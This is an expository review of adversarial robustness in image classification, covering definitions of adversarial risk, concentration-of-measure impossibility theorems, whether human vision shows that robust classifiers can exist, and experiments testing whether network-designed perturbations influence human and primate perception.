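The constant-in-the-ball risk at x requires only one correct label, which the dataset supplies, while the exact version requires a correct label for every z in the ball. Under the usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, each of the 3,072 values can move up to 8 steps either way, so a ball can contain about 17^3,072 images, or roughly 10^3,780. Nobody has labels for these images, so *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) uses the corrupted-instance version.

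A panel can check the single image that an attack produces, which shows whether the model was wrong to change its answer. It cannot search a ball for images on which people would change their minds while the model does not, because human judgment provides no gradient to guide the search, as a network's gradient guides an attack.

The constant version therefore remains the usual one, even in theoretical work where computing labels is not an obstacle. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), a thesis, uses the exact version and describes it as much less studied. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) and *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) both define adversarial risk against the original label. Lange and colleagues mainly work with the "boundary volume", which is the probability that a random input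 lies within a given distance of a change in the classifier's answer. It does not involve correct labels. The boundary volume plus the ordinary error rate is an upper limit on the constant-in-the-ball risk. A classifier that gives every input the same answer has a boundary volume of zero.

Some papers use both definitions. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) introduce the problem with the exact version but use the constant one in their formal definition. This may be harmless for their purposes, but the two versions lead to different conclusions in theorems about whether robust classifiers can exist.

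### The error region and the concentration theorem

Bubeck and colleagues listed four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has yet found the right algorithm. The impossibility theorems support the first. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) proved the most general of them in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, using the exact definition.

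The *error region* E of a classifier is the set of inputs on which it disagrees with the oracle:

E = { z : f(z) ≠ O(z) }

An attacker can turn x into a mistake exactly when some point of E lies within ε of x. The set of all such x is the ε-expansion of E, written E_ε. If μ is the probability distribution of inputs, the ordinary error rate is μ(E) and the exact-in-the-ball risk is μ(E_ε).

So the question is how much a region grows when one adds everything within ε of it. The answer depends on its shape, but one can ask for the smallest possible growth. The *concentration function* gives the least probability that an expanded region can have, if the region itself has probability at least α:

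h(μ, α, ε) = inf { μ(A_ε) : μ(A) ≥ α }

Here "inf" means the greatest lower bound over all regions A. If a classifier's error rate is at least α, its error region is one of those regions, so

R_exact(f) ≥ h(μ, α, ε)

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) state the theorem in this form in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. Nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions, because for any region A, a classifier that matches the oracle outside A and differs from it inside A has risk exactly μ(A_ε).

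The theorem is alarming only if h is large, as it is in many high-dimensional spaces. These spaces have concentration of measure, which means that almost every point lies close to any region of non-negligible probability. The original proof by Mahloujifar and colleagues starts from a weaker assumption. Suppose that any region covering at least half the inputs comes within distance b of all but 1% of them, and that a classifier's error rate is 2%. If at most half of all inputs were within b of a mistake, the rest would cover at least half the space, so all but 1% of inputs would lie within b of them. Mistakes make up 2% of inputs, so at least one would lie within b of an input that is farther than b from every mistake, which is a contradiction. More than half of all inputs must therefore be within b of a mistake. Applying the assumption again to this larger region shows that at least 99% of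 inputs are within 2b of a mistake.

### A calculation for Gaussian inputs

For one distribution there is an exact formula. Suppose that each of the 3,072 values of an input is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With distance measured in the ℓ2 norm, the concentration function is

h(μ, α, ε) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The formula follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, restate and extend to other distances. The inequality shows that the region with the smallest expansion is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary.

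For an error rate of 5%, Φ⁻¹(0.05) = −1.645, so a budget of 1.645 gives Φ(0), which is one half. At least half of all inputs therefore lie within ℓ2 distance 1.645 of a mistake. A typical input has length √3,072, or about 55, so the perturbation is about 3% as long as the input.

Suppose the error region is a half-space containing every input whose first of 3,072 values is below −1.645, which is 5% of inputs. An attacker who can lower that value by 1.645 can reach the error region from any input whose first value is below 0, which is half of all inputs. If the error region had another shape but the same probability, an attacker who could move inputs the same distance in any direction could reach it from at least as many inputs.

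The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula, but the typical length of an input grows with its square root. For an ImageNet picture, which has 150,528 values, the typical length would be about 388, and the same budget of 1.645 would be about 0.4% of it. Greater accuracy raises the budget an attacker needs only slowly. To reach half of all inputs, the attacker needs a budget of 2.33 when the error rate is 1%, and 4.75 when it is one in a million. With a smaller budget of 0.5, the lower bound for the classifier with a 5% error rate falls to 12.6%.

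Diochnos and colleagues obtained similar figures for random strings of bits. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of 10,000-bit strings, an attacker can raise its risk to 50% by flipping up to about 117 bits per string, and to 99% by flipping up to about 234.

### What the concentration function leaves out

The concentration function h depends on the distribution of inputs, the error rate and the budget, but not on the labels. As Zhang and Evans point out, reassigning the correct labels in any way would leave h unchanged. The bound is therefore equally strong for a task with two widely separated classes and for one with labels scattered at random, though the first is easier to learn robustly.

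They illustrate the problem with inputs from two Gaussian clusters, one for each class. The region with the smallest expansion is a half-space at the far side of one cluster, away from the boundary between the classes. A classifier that approached the theoretical limit would have to misclassify those easy inputs while correctly classifying the ambiguous ones near the boundary, and no sensible training method would produce it. Adding information about labels to the bound brings it closer to the performance of real models.

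The theorem also requires an error rate above zero. If f agrees with O everywhere, the error region and its expansion are both empty, so the exact-in-the-ball risk is zero at any budget, even for Gaussian inputs in 3,072 dimensions. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to people if their own judgment defines O.

Zero error on ordinary inputs is not enough for this exemption. Gourdeau and colleagues describe strings of bits in which the first two bits are always equal. The correct label is the first bit, but a learner that uses the second bit instead will never make a mistake on these strings. An attacker who flips either bit makes the two rules disagree, so the exact-in-the-ball risk is 1 at a budget of one bit. The error region has probability zero, but it is one bit flip away from every input. The theorem gives no useful bound here because h is zero when α is zero.

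Image classifiers may be in a similar position. A camera would be unlikely to record an image produced by an attack, so a model could classify nearly all photographs correctly and still make mistakes on images close to each of them. Concentration is only one way for errors to end up near most inputs.

It is also unclear whether photographs are concentrated. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues caution that the impossibility results depend on assumptions about the data that may not hold for real tasks, and developed a way to estimate h from samples. With an improved method, Prescott and colleagues estimated that concentration alone would allow robustness above 93% on CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The best models fall well short of that, so concentration cannot be the main reason for their errors.

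### A theorem that covers perfect classifiers

In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved a result that applies even to a classifier that makes no errors on unaltered inputs, because they used a different definition of an adversarial example. For an input x from class c, they call an input z an adversarial example if it lies within ε of x and the classifier does not label it c. If the classifier labeled x correctly, the perturbation has changed its output. The definition applies whether or not c is still the correct label for z, so this is a constant-in-the-ball result.

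In their setting, every input is a point in a cube whose n sides run from 0 to 1, as for images with scaled pixel values. Each class has a probability density on the cube, which measures how tightly its members are packed, and the density of class c never exceeds some finite number U_c. The classifier divides the cube into regions, one per label, and the region for c takes up no more than half of the volume. Then for ℓ2 perturbations, a random member of class c is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within ε, with probability at least

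1 − U_c · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

(This is the version that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give. The original has 2π in the exponent, but the inequality it starts from yields π.)

The proof again expands a region, this time the set of points that the classifier does not label c. This set covers at least half of the cube, so its ε-expansion covers all but a fraction exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the volume. Members of class c are safe only in the remaining volume. Since their density is at most U_c, the probability that one falls there is at most U_c times that fraction.

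The theorem still holds if the classifier is the oracle itself, but it then means that most members of the class are within ε of an input whose correct label is different. The oracle labels both inputs correctly, and its exact-in-the-ball risk remains zero.

| | Concentration theorem | Shafahi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| An attack succeeds if | f(z) differs from the correct label of z | f(z) differs from the class of x |
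| Region that expands | the classifier's errors | everything the classifier does not label c |
| Main assumption | an error rate above zero and concentrated inputs | bounded class densities |
| Bound for a perfect classifier | none | yes |

The bound's practical significance depends on U_c. The smallest possible value is 1, for a class spread evenly over all possible images, most of which look like coloured static. With U_c = 1 and ε = 1, at least 99.3% of the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example, even though ε is small compared with the cube for CIFAR-10 images, which is about 55 units from corner to corner.

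Now suppose a class is spread evenly over all images whose pixel values are all in the darker half of the range. Most of these images still look like static, but they fill only 1 part in 2^3,072 of the cube, so the class's density is 2^3,072. The bound stays below zero, and so guarantees nothing, until ε reaches about 26, while the standard ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. A class of recognisable cats would fill a far smaller part of the cube.

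Shafahi and colleagues discuss this limitation. Neighbouring pixels in real images are strongly correlated, which packs the images of a class closely together and makes U_c large. To test the common idea that high resolution makes classifiers fragile, they also replaced each pixel of an MNIST digit with a block of identical pixels. They proved that doubling the width and height exactly doubles the ℓ2 perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier. The ℓ2 length of the image doubles too, so the larger digits are no easier to attack in principle. Networks with ordinary training still became much easier to fool as the digits grew, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to the training. They conclude that the question in their title is "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the choice of distance.

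They also considered a classifier that can answer "don't know". It could assign class labels only in a small part of the cube and abstain everywhere else, which would avoid confident mistakes. An attacker could still make it useless by pushing images into the region where it abstains. Under the exact definition, whether that counts as a successful attack depends on whether people still recognise the altered image.

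More recent measurements suggest that photographs do not meet the density assumption. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank high-resolution images to a series of smaller sizes, which changed the number of values but not the content. They found that each class occupies an exponentially smaller part of the space as resolution rises, so U_c grows fast enough to make the bound empty at suitable budgets. The theorem then no longer rules out a robust classifier, but this does not prove that one exists. The networks in these experiments still became easier to attack at higher resolutions, and the researchers leave open whether the data's geometry or the networks' design is the cause.

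## The argument that human vision proves robust classification possible

A person who looks at a perturbed photograph of a cat usually still sees a cat, so at least one system seems to do what the impossibility theorems appear to forbid. Researchers often conclude that a robust image classifier must exist. Written out in full, the argument has two premises:

1. The correct label for an image is the one people judge it to have.
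2. For nearly all natural images, people's judgment would stay the same after any perturbation within the budget.

The function that gives every image the label people would choose therefore makes few errors and has low adversarial risk. It is a robust classifier, whether or not anyone can program it.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, use the argument against the theorems. They describe people as "an example of a classifier" with very good, though imperfect, robust accuracy against ℓ2 attacks, and look for the assumption under which the theorems do not apply to photographs. Bubeck and colleagues write more cautiously that "humans seem to be robust classifiers with low error rate". Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, say only that if scientists knew conclusively that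 the brain could resist some class of adversarial examples, this would be an "existence proof" for a similar mechanism in machines.

The evidence for the second premise is narrower than the premise itself, which covers every perturbation within the budget, including any that someone might design for people. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) first describes networks as "nowhere near as robust as human vision", then makes the weaker claim that the perturbations which fool networks do not fool people. Attackers designed those perturbations for networks. A network can also look robust when it faces only images made for a different network, as one of Szegedy and colleagues' digit classifiers did.

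### The argument under each definition of risk

Under exact-in-the-ball risk, the conclusion follows from the first premise without the second. The labelling oracle O always agrees with itself, so its risk is zero at any budget. This would be true even if people changed their minds whenever one pixel value moved by one step, or if O had assigned every image a label at random. We therefore learn nothing about human vision from the conclusion. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues accordingly remark that this definition of risk makes sense only for classifiers that are less than ideal.

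Elsayed and colleagues point out that if a mistake means a departure from human judgment, nobody could construct an adversarial example for people. They therefore use the constant definition, comparing people's answers on a perturbed image with the label people gave the original.

Under that definition, the oracle's risk is the share of images that an attacker could alter, within the budget, so that people would label them differently. The second premise is that this share is small, and the conclusion restates that premise. The argument is valid, but it depends entirely on a measurement of that share.

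Human robustness to adversarial perturbations is hard to measure because people provide no gradients for an attack to follow, and their answers vary from one viewing to the next and depend on what they saw before. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) propose the "crocodile conjecture", that no perturbation of ℓ∞ size 0.01 could make people see a photograph of bananas as a crocodile. They consider exceptions exceedingly unlikely but say that, strictly speaking, it is unknown whether any exist.

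Their conjecture is also weaker than the second premise. A size of 0.01 allows each value to change by about 2.5 steps, while the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows 8. The conjecture concerns a class that the attacker picks in advance, whereas the premise fails if people see anything other than bananas, or nothing recognisable. Bartoldson and colleagues report that people often misclassify attacked CIFAR-10 images, so the premise may be false at the budget most researchers use.

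### One person as the classifier

The argument becomes less trivial under the exact definition if the classifier is one person and the panel supplies the correct labels. In CIFAR-10H, the original label received 95% of the votes on average. The panel's most common answer received at least as many, so a randomly chosen participant disagreed with it on at most about 5% of images. Such a person has an error region, as any network does, so the claim that this person is robust could be false.

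Suppose a person misclassifies 5% of photographs, and photographs are distributed like the Gaussian inputs of the concentration theorem. Half of all photographs would then lie within 1.645 standard deviations of an image that the person gets wrong. The pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about a quarter of their full range, so this distance is about 0.41. An attacker allowed the standard ℓ2 perturbation of up to 0.5 could fool the person on at least 64% of photographs.

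Real photographs are not Gaussian, but copies of one photograph with random Gaussian noise added are. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, apply the same inequality to such copies. If the noise has spread σ and a classifier gets a share μ of the copies wrong (with μ below one half), then at least half of the copies lie within an ℓ2 distance of

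−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

of an error. The result assumes nothing about the classifier, so it holds for a person too. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.23, although the noise in a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 5.54. For more than half of the noisy copies to be safe at a budget of 0.5, the person would have to misread fewer than about 3 in 10 million.

Few people could answer that many questions without pressing a wrong button, and such slips complicate the idea of a person's adversarial risk. A classifier gives one answer per image, but a person may answer differently the second time. One remedy is to record the person's first answer to each image and reuse it. But if the person slips at random on one image in a hundred, every ball of about 10^3,780 images will almost certainly contain recorded slips, so the exact-in-the-ball risk will be practically 1. No attacker could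 exploit these slips, because nobody can predict where they will occur.

It makes more sense to assign each image the answer the person would give most often over many viewings. The remaining disagreements with the panel are systematic, and an attacker could look for them. The 5% figure also includes occasional slips, so the rate of systematic disagreement is probably lower, by an unknown amount. People certainly make some systematic errors. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) mentions camouflage, disguises and mirrors, though these are not small perturbations of a stored image.

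### What human stability would imply about photographs

If careful measurements showed that people classify images stably under small perturbations, they would count against modelling photographs as the output of a smooth generator with Gaussian inputs. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) make this inference precise in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*. They assume that a generator produces each image from d independent standard normal numbers, and that moving those numbers by a distance r moves the image by at most L·r. For any classifier that assigns no more than half of the images to one class, over 80% of images then have a perturbation of length 2L that changes the classifier's answer. If d = 1,000, L = 1, and images are scaled to have the same average length as the generator's inputs, 2L is about 6% of an image's typical length.

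Since "any classifier" includes people, either small perturbations can change what people see, or no smooth, high-dimensional generator of this kind describes natural images, or both. Bubeck and colleagues prefer the second option and suggest that L may be extremely large for real images. Someone who doubts that people are stable can accept the same theorem and choose the first, so deciding between the two requires evidence about people.

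Pal and colleagues derive a different consequence for images scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. If a classifier's constant-in-the-ball risk is at most δ for an ℓ2 budget ε, then at least one class has a share 1 − δ of its images in a set that fills at most a fraction exp(−nε) of the region the classifier assigns to that class. This is because robust images must lie more than ε inside the region's boundary, and nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional region is close to its boundary. For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.5 before scaling, the fraction is about 1 in 10^24.

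They call such data "concentrated", which is confusing because concentration of measure works against robustness. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the clearer word "localized" for the property they measured in real image classes. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the photographs in a typical class vary in only about 20 dimensions, both in CIFAR-10, where images have 3,072 dimensions, and in ImageNet, where they have 150,528. Photographs therefore seem to meet this requirement for robustness, and we can see this without experiments on people.

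Localization is not sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if the classes are also far enough apart. In the simplest case, any two images from different classes are more than 2ε apart. The classifier can then give each class's label to everything within ε of that class's images, and no allowed perturbation will move an image into another class's region. Under the constant definition, then, a robust classifier can exist without human stability, because its existence depends on where the unaltered photographs lie and not on what people would see in the perturbed ones.

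Certified defences are also evidence that robust classification is possible, since the ImageNet classifier that Cohen and colleagues certified is partly robust. Human vision would be needed as evidence only for the much higher robustness that nobody has certified.

Salvatore and colleagues also compare the 20 dimensions of photographs with the number of dimensions in which a network's high-confidence images vary. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the set of all images assigned to a class with over 90% confidence varied in about 3,060 dimensions. They take the gap as a sign that networks and people disagree severely, and as the reason every image is close to every class. But the human counterpart of the network's set for cats is every image people would call a cat, including noisy and distorted copies as well as photographs. If people tolerate every small perturbation, that set extends at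 least a little way in all 3,072 directions.

### A theorem about every possible image

Pal and colleagues' escape route depends on photographs being special. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove a theorem about all possible arrays of pixel values, most of which look like static. They call a class "interesting" if it contains at least one array but no more than half of them. For images of n by n pixels with h values per pixel, and any c > 0, the theorem says that

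fewer than 2·exp(−2c²) of the arrays in an interesting class keep their label under every change to 2 + c·√h·n values.

With c = 1.5, changing 85 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10-sized image is enough to move over 97% of the class's arrays out of the class. At 224 by 224 pixels, it takes 584 values, about 0.4% of the total.

The proof treats two arrays as neighbours if they differ in one value. Any set that is not too large grows rapidly when one adds its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. If too many arrays in the class were 85 or more changes from its edge, adding everything within that distance would give more arrays than the class contains. But all of these arrays would have to belong to the class, which is a contradiction.

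To apply this to people, Dai and Gifford imagine a person in a room with a monitor. The person labels each new image or leaves it unlabelled, and a computer stores the answer for the next time that image appears. If at least half of all arrays get no label, the labelled ones form an interesting class. Changing a few values could therefore turn most labelled arrays into unlabelled ones. Dai and Gifford conclude that "the human visual system is not robust either", and that a computer system aligned with human vision ought not to be robust to small perturbations.

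The researchers draw the outline of a parachute over a photograph and over random static, as an example of a small change that people do notice. The drawing changes few pixels, but people see a parachute in both images. The researchers acknowledge that such a drawing can still be large in the ℓ2 norm.

The choice of norm limits what the bounds imply for the usual benchmarks. For 8-bit colour images of CIFAR-10's size, the bounds guarantee nothing until the ℓ2 length of the change reaches about 1.6, over three times the standard budget. They also give no useful limit for ℓ∞ attacks, because the required change approaches the full range of a pixel value.

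More importantly, the theorem gives every array equal weight. Suppose people can still recognise the cat in a photograph when each value changes by up to 60 steps. If no value hits the end of its range, there are about 10^2,618 times as many copies with changes of up to 60 steps as copies with changes of up to 8. Nearly all the arrays that people would call a cat are then very noisy, so it is unsurprising that a few more changes can make them unrecognisable. Clean photographs are such a tiny share of the labelled arrays that all of them could be among the exceptions the theorem allows. The theorem shows that people cannot be robust on all images, which is compatible with the second premise because that premise concerns only natural images.

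### Whether anyone can find the classifier

Even if a robust classifier exists, training one may be impossible in practice. Bubeck and colleagues considered four explanations for the vulnerability of all known classifiers: no robust classifier exists, training one takes too much data, training one takes too much computing power, or nobody has found the right algorithm. They cite human vision as evidence against the first, which leaves the other three open. They also prove that if a robust classifier exists, a shortage of data is less likely to be the obstacle. Suppose a finite list of candidate classifiers includes a robust one. A learner could test every candidate against the worst allowed perturbations of the training examples and keep the best. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so squaring the length of the list doubles the data needed.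 They extend the result to infinite families under standard assumptions about how the data arise.

Finding a robust classifier may still take too much computation. A network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, and no computer could test them all. A cleverer search might not need to, but Bubeck and colleagues construct a task on which a large family of searches fails. In this task, an algorithm can quickly learn a simple linear rule that classifies ordinary inputs, and a modest number of examples would, in principle, identify a robust classifier. Yet no efficient algorithm can find that classifier using only approximate averages over the data. Most known learning methods use only such averages, including stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train networks.

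Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) strengthened the result in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*. They constructed a task for which some classifier tolerates perturbations about as large as the inputs themselves, but no efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. The two results show that the existence of a robust classifier does not guarantee that training will find it, though both tasks are artificial and neither result shows that recognising cats is similarly hard.

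A defender of the argument can reply that a brain is more than an existence proof, because it learned to recognise cats from finite experience and with finite computation. If its judgments are robust, then classifying photographs is not one of those intractable tasks, and neither data nor computation is an absolute barrier. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that no physical learner can achieve robust vision. It is less helpful for predicting what a network can learn from labelled photographs, because the brain learned from different data and started with structure inherited through evolution.

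A child sees continuous video, in which objects move and turn, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 separate training thumbnails. The child also inherits a visual system that evolved over millions of years. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) argues that evolution favoured reliability, with visual illusions as a minor drawback. If robustness depends on this inheritance, the data and computation that produced it far exceed the experience of one childhood.

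Adding more data of the usual kind may not close the gap. Salvatore and colleagues examined CLIP, which was trained on a massive collection of images paired with text. The images that strongly matched a description such as "a photo of a bedroom" varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and the result was much the same for a string of gibberish.

The eye also filters what reaches the brain. Elsayed and colleagues point out that the eye sees fine detail only in about the central 5 degrees of the visual field, so a perturbation that depends on fine detail elsewhere has no effect until the person looks there. People move their eyes to explore a scene, and the visual cortex has many times more feedback connections than forward ones. The networks in their study process a whole image once, at uniform resolution, with no feedback.

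The eye's uneven blur alone does not seem to explain human robustness. Elsayed and colleagues put a layer that imitates this blur in front of ten networks. They could still compute gradients through the layer, and the perturbations they found, with an ℓ∞ size of 32 steps, also fooled two networks they had not used to design them.

These differences do not affect the claim that a robust function exists. A person who looks at a stored image for as long as necessary and then names it assigns a label to an array of pixels, however their eyes and brain produced the label. The differences matter for whether a network can learn such a function from labelled still images, because no brain has had to learn that way.

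## Experiments on whether small perturbations change what people see

To test whether small perturbations change the labels people give, researchers design perturbations that fool neural networks, show the altered images to people, and check whether their answers shift in the same direction as the networks'. They use networks to design the perturbations because they can't compute gradients for human perception. The outcome depends at least as much on which network the perturbation was designed to fool as on the perturbation's size.

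### Glimpses of altered photographs

Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 participants photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, following each one with a rapid series of high-contrast patterns that interrupted further processing of the image. Participants pressed one of two buttons to classify the photograph as a cat or a dog, a spider or a snake, or broccoli or cabbage, depending on the session. People make mistakes at this speed even on unaltered photographs, so a slight influence from a perturbation can show up in the error rate.

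The researchers designed each perturbation to fool ten ImageNet networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many systems is more likely to fool another. The perturbations had an ℓ∞ size of 32 out of 255, large enough for people to notice on the screen. They tended to break up or sharpen edges, alter textures and make use of dark regions, where a small change stands out.

Participants made more mistakes on the altered photographs than on the originals. Any visible disturbance might have that effect, so the researchers also turned each perturbation upside down before adding it. The flipped perturbation had the same size and texture but no longer lined up with the photograph, and people made fewer mistakes. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), by a larger team that includes all the original researchers,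 gives the difference in error rate as 4 to 9 percentage points.

In another condition, the photograph showed neither of the two classes. For example, a photograph of an airplane might have a perturbation designed to make networks classify it as a dog, and the participant still had to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups of sessions, people chose the perturbation's target more than half the time. The perturbations therefore pushed people towards a particular answer and did not just degrade the pictures.

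Wichmann and Geirhos object that the experiment deliberately made recognition hard. People classified only about 75% of the unaltered photographs correctly, when guessing would give 50%. The two classes always resembled each other, and the photographs extended well beyond the small central area where vision is sharp. Wichmann and Geirhos reserve the term "adversarial example" for a tiny perturbation that works on any picture, including one that people normally recognise easily. They exclude pictures that are already hard or ambiguous, and known visual illusions, which depend on very particular arrangements of shapes.

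The effect persisted when Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the aligned perturbations and 8.9% with the flipped ones. The researchers acknowledge that perturbations this large may work partly by hiding the details that distinguish a cat from a dog.

### Weak preferences with unlimited time

To detect the influence of smaller perturbations, Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to compare two pictures instead of asking what one picture showed. Participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and chose which looked more like a cat, for instance. In one experiment, the photograph showed neither a cat nor a truck, but the perturbation in one copy pushed networks towards "cat" and the perturbation in the other pushed them towards "truck". The photograph's content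 favours neither copy, so even a faint influence from the perturbations can affect the choice. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three such experiments, with ℓ∞ budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps.

People chose the copy that the networks favoured slightly more often than chance. In the experiment with two competing targets, they chose it 52% of the time at a budget of 2 steps, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to design the perturbations. The preference grew with the budget. Averaged over all four budgets, it was between 3 and 7 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing. People gave different answers about the same pair of pictures when the question changed from "cat" to "truck", so they were not simply choosing the sharper or less damaged copy.

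A bias of 52% means two more choices in every hundred than chance, which only a large experiment can detect. Even at 16 steps, people still made relatively few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues showed them single altered pictures and asked for the class.

Perturbations designed for networks may influence people because they contain faint traces of features that people also use. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) averaged the perturbations generated from 270 networks for the same photograph, which cancelled much of the noise peculiar to each network. The average often looked like a negative of the photographed object, showing the outline of a shark, for example. People shown only the averaged perturbation, with increased contrast, named the photograph's class 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

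Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could guess a network's mistake. They ran eight untimed experiments with 1,800 online participants, most of whom guessed which label a network had given a picture. Many of the pictures were abstract patterns that a network confidently labelled as objects. When participants chose between the network's label and a random one, they picked the network's 74% of the time. When they chose from 48 labels, 88% of participants picked the network's label more often than chance would predict.

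That last figure overstates the agreement. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that a participant who matched the network on only two of the 48 pictures counted as agreeing with it. By this method, 45% of participants who could not see the pictures would also count as agreeing. The average participant matched the network on about 10% of the pictures, against 2% by chance. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched it on half of the pictures.

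Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether people recognised anything in the abstract patterns. They showed ten of the patterns to two groups of 100 people. The first group chose between the network's label and three random alternatives, and picked the network's label 49.8% of the time, about twice the 25% expected by chance. The second group chose between the network's label and three alternatives that also suited the pattern, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for a fluorescent orange curve that the network called a volcano. This group picked the network's label only 28.5% of the time. People who recognised a volcano would have chosen that label whatever the alternatives were.

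Two of Zhou and Firestone's experiments are closer to the usual attacks because they altered recognisable pictures. In one, people saw perturbed MNIST digits and guessed which wrong digit the network had output. They were right 16% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. In the other, people saw photographs with a small noisy patch in one corner and chose the network's label over a random one 73.5% of the time, but the patches were plainly visible and sometimes looked like miniature pictures of the target. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could do the same when an attack makes minuscule changes to every pixel. Participants could also guess the network's answer without misreading the picture themselves.

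### Neurons in the monkey brain

The perturbations in these experiments came mainly from attacks on ordinary networks. Adversarially trained networks proved to be much better models of primate vision. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) first showed this in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*. They recorded from 21 single sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects. They fitted an adversarially trained network to the recordings, used it to design perturbations, and showed the monkey each altered picture for 100 milliseconds. They then refitted the network to the new responses and repeated the process over six days.

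Each site responded more strongly to some kinds of object than to others. On average, a perturbation of ℓ2 length 4 was enough to make a site respond as strongly to a picture from a non-preferred category as to one from its preferred category. Turning a single black pixel white is a perturbation of length 1.73. Even perturbations of length 1 changed the sites' responses, although people could barely detect them. When 50 people judged whether two pictures shown in quick succession were identical, they detected these perturbations with 51% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

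The sites were about a tenth as sensitive as the units of an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than those of adversarially trained networks. Perception nevertheless seems stable. Guo and colleagues suggest that recognition may be less robust than people assume, or that the brain may correct the errors by combining signals from many neurons or at a later stage.

Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that sensitive neurons do not show whether perception is fragile. A system can be robust even if its parts are not, because its answer depends on how it combines their outputs. They assume that the altered pictures did not fool the monkey, and conclude that the brain must represent an object's category across many neurons.

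A follow-up study fits this view. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, recorded from groups of about ten sites in three macaques and used image perturbations to try to push each group's activity in a chosen direction. In one experiment they raised the activity of three sites, one at a time, by 3.5 to 5.4 times the normal spread of its responses, while the other sites changed little. The researchers themselves found the perturbations nearly imperceptible. They suggest that many different states of this brain area may go with similar perceptions, but they did not test what the monkeys recognised, and it would take behavioural tests to show whether such perturbations change what anyone sees.

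### Adversarially trained networks as guides

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether small perturbations change what people see. ("Robustified ANNs" are artificial neural networks that have had adversarial training.) The 119 online participants saw a picture for 200 milliseconds at the centre of their gaze, with no patterns afterwards to interrupt processing. They then had unlimited time to choose one of nine labels: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect.

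The researchers used PGD to generate perturbations for four networks with the same architecture. One was trained normally, and the others were trained adversarially with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The researchers designed some perturbations to make the network predict any class other than the original, and others to make it predict a class chosen in advance.

The most effective perturbations came from the network trained with a budget of 3. When its perturbations had an ℓ2 length of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original class. When they targeted a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Perturbations of the same length from the ordinary network had little effect. Blending in part of a photograph from the target class did not make people more likely to choose that class, and people still recognised pictures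 with random noise of that length.

The result held with longer displays and other photographs. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often people chose a class other than the original. When the starting images were photographs from the internet and social media, people chose the target class 55% of the time.

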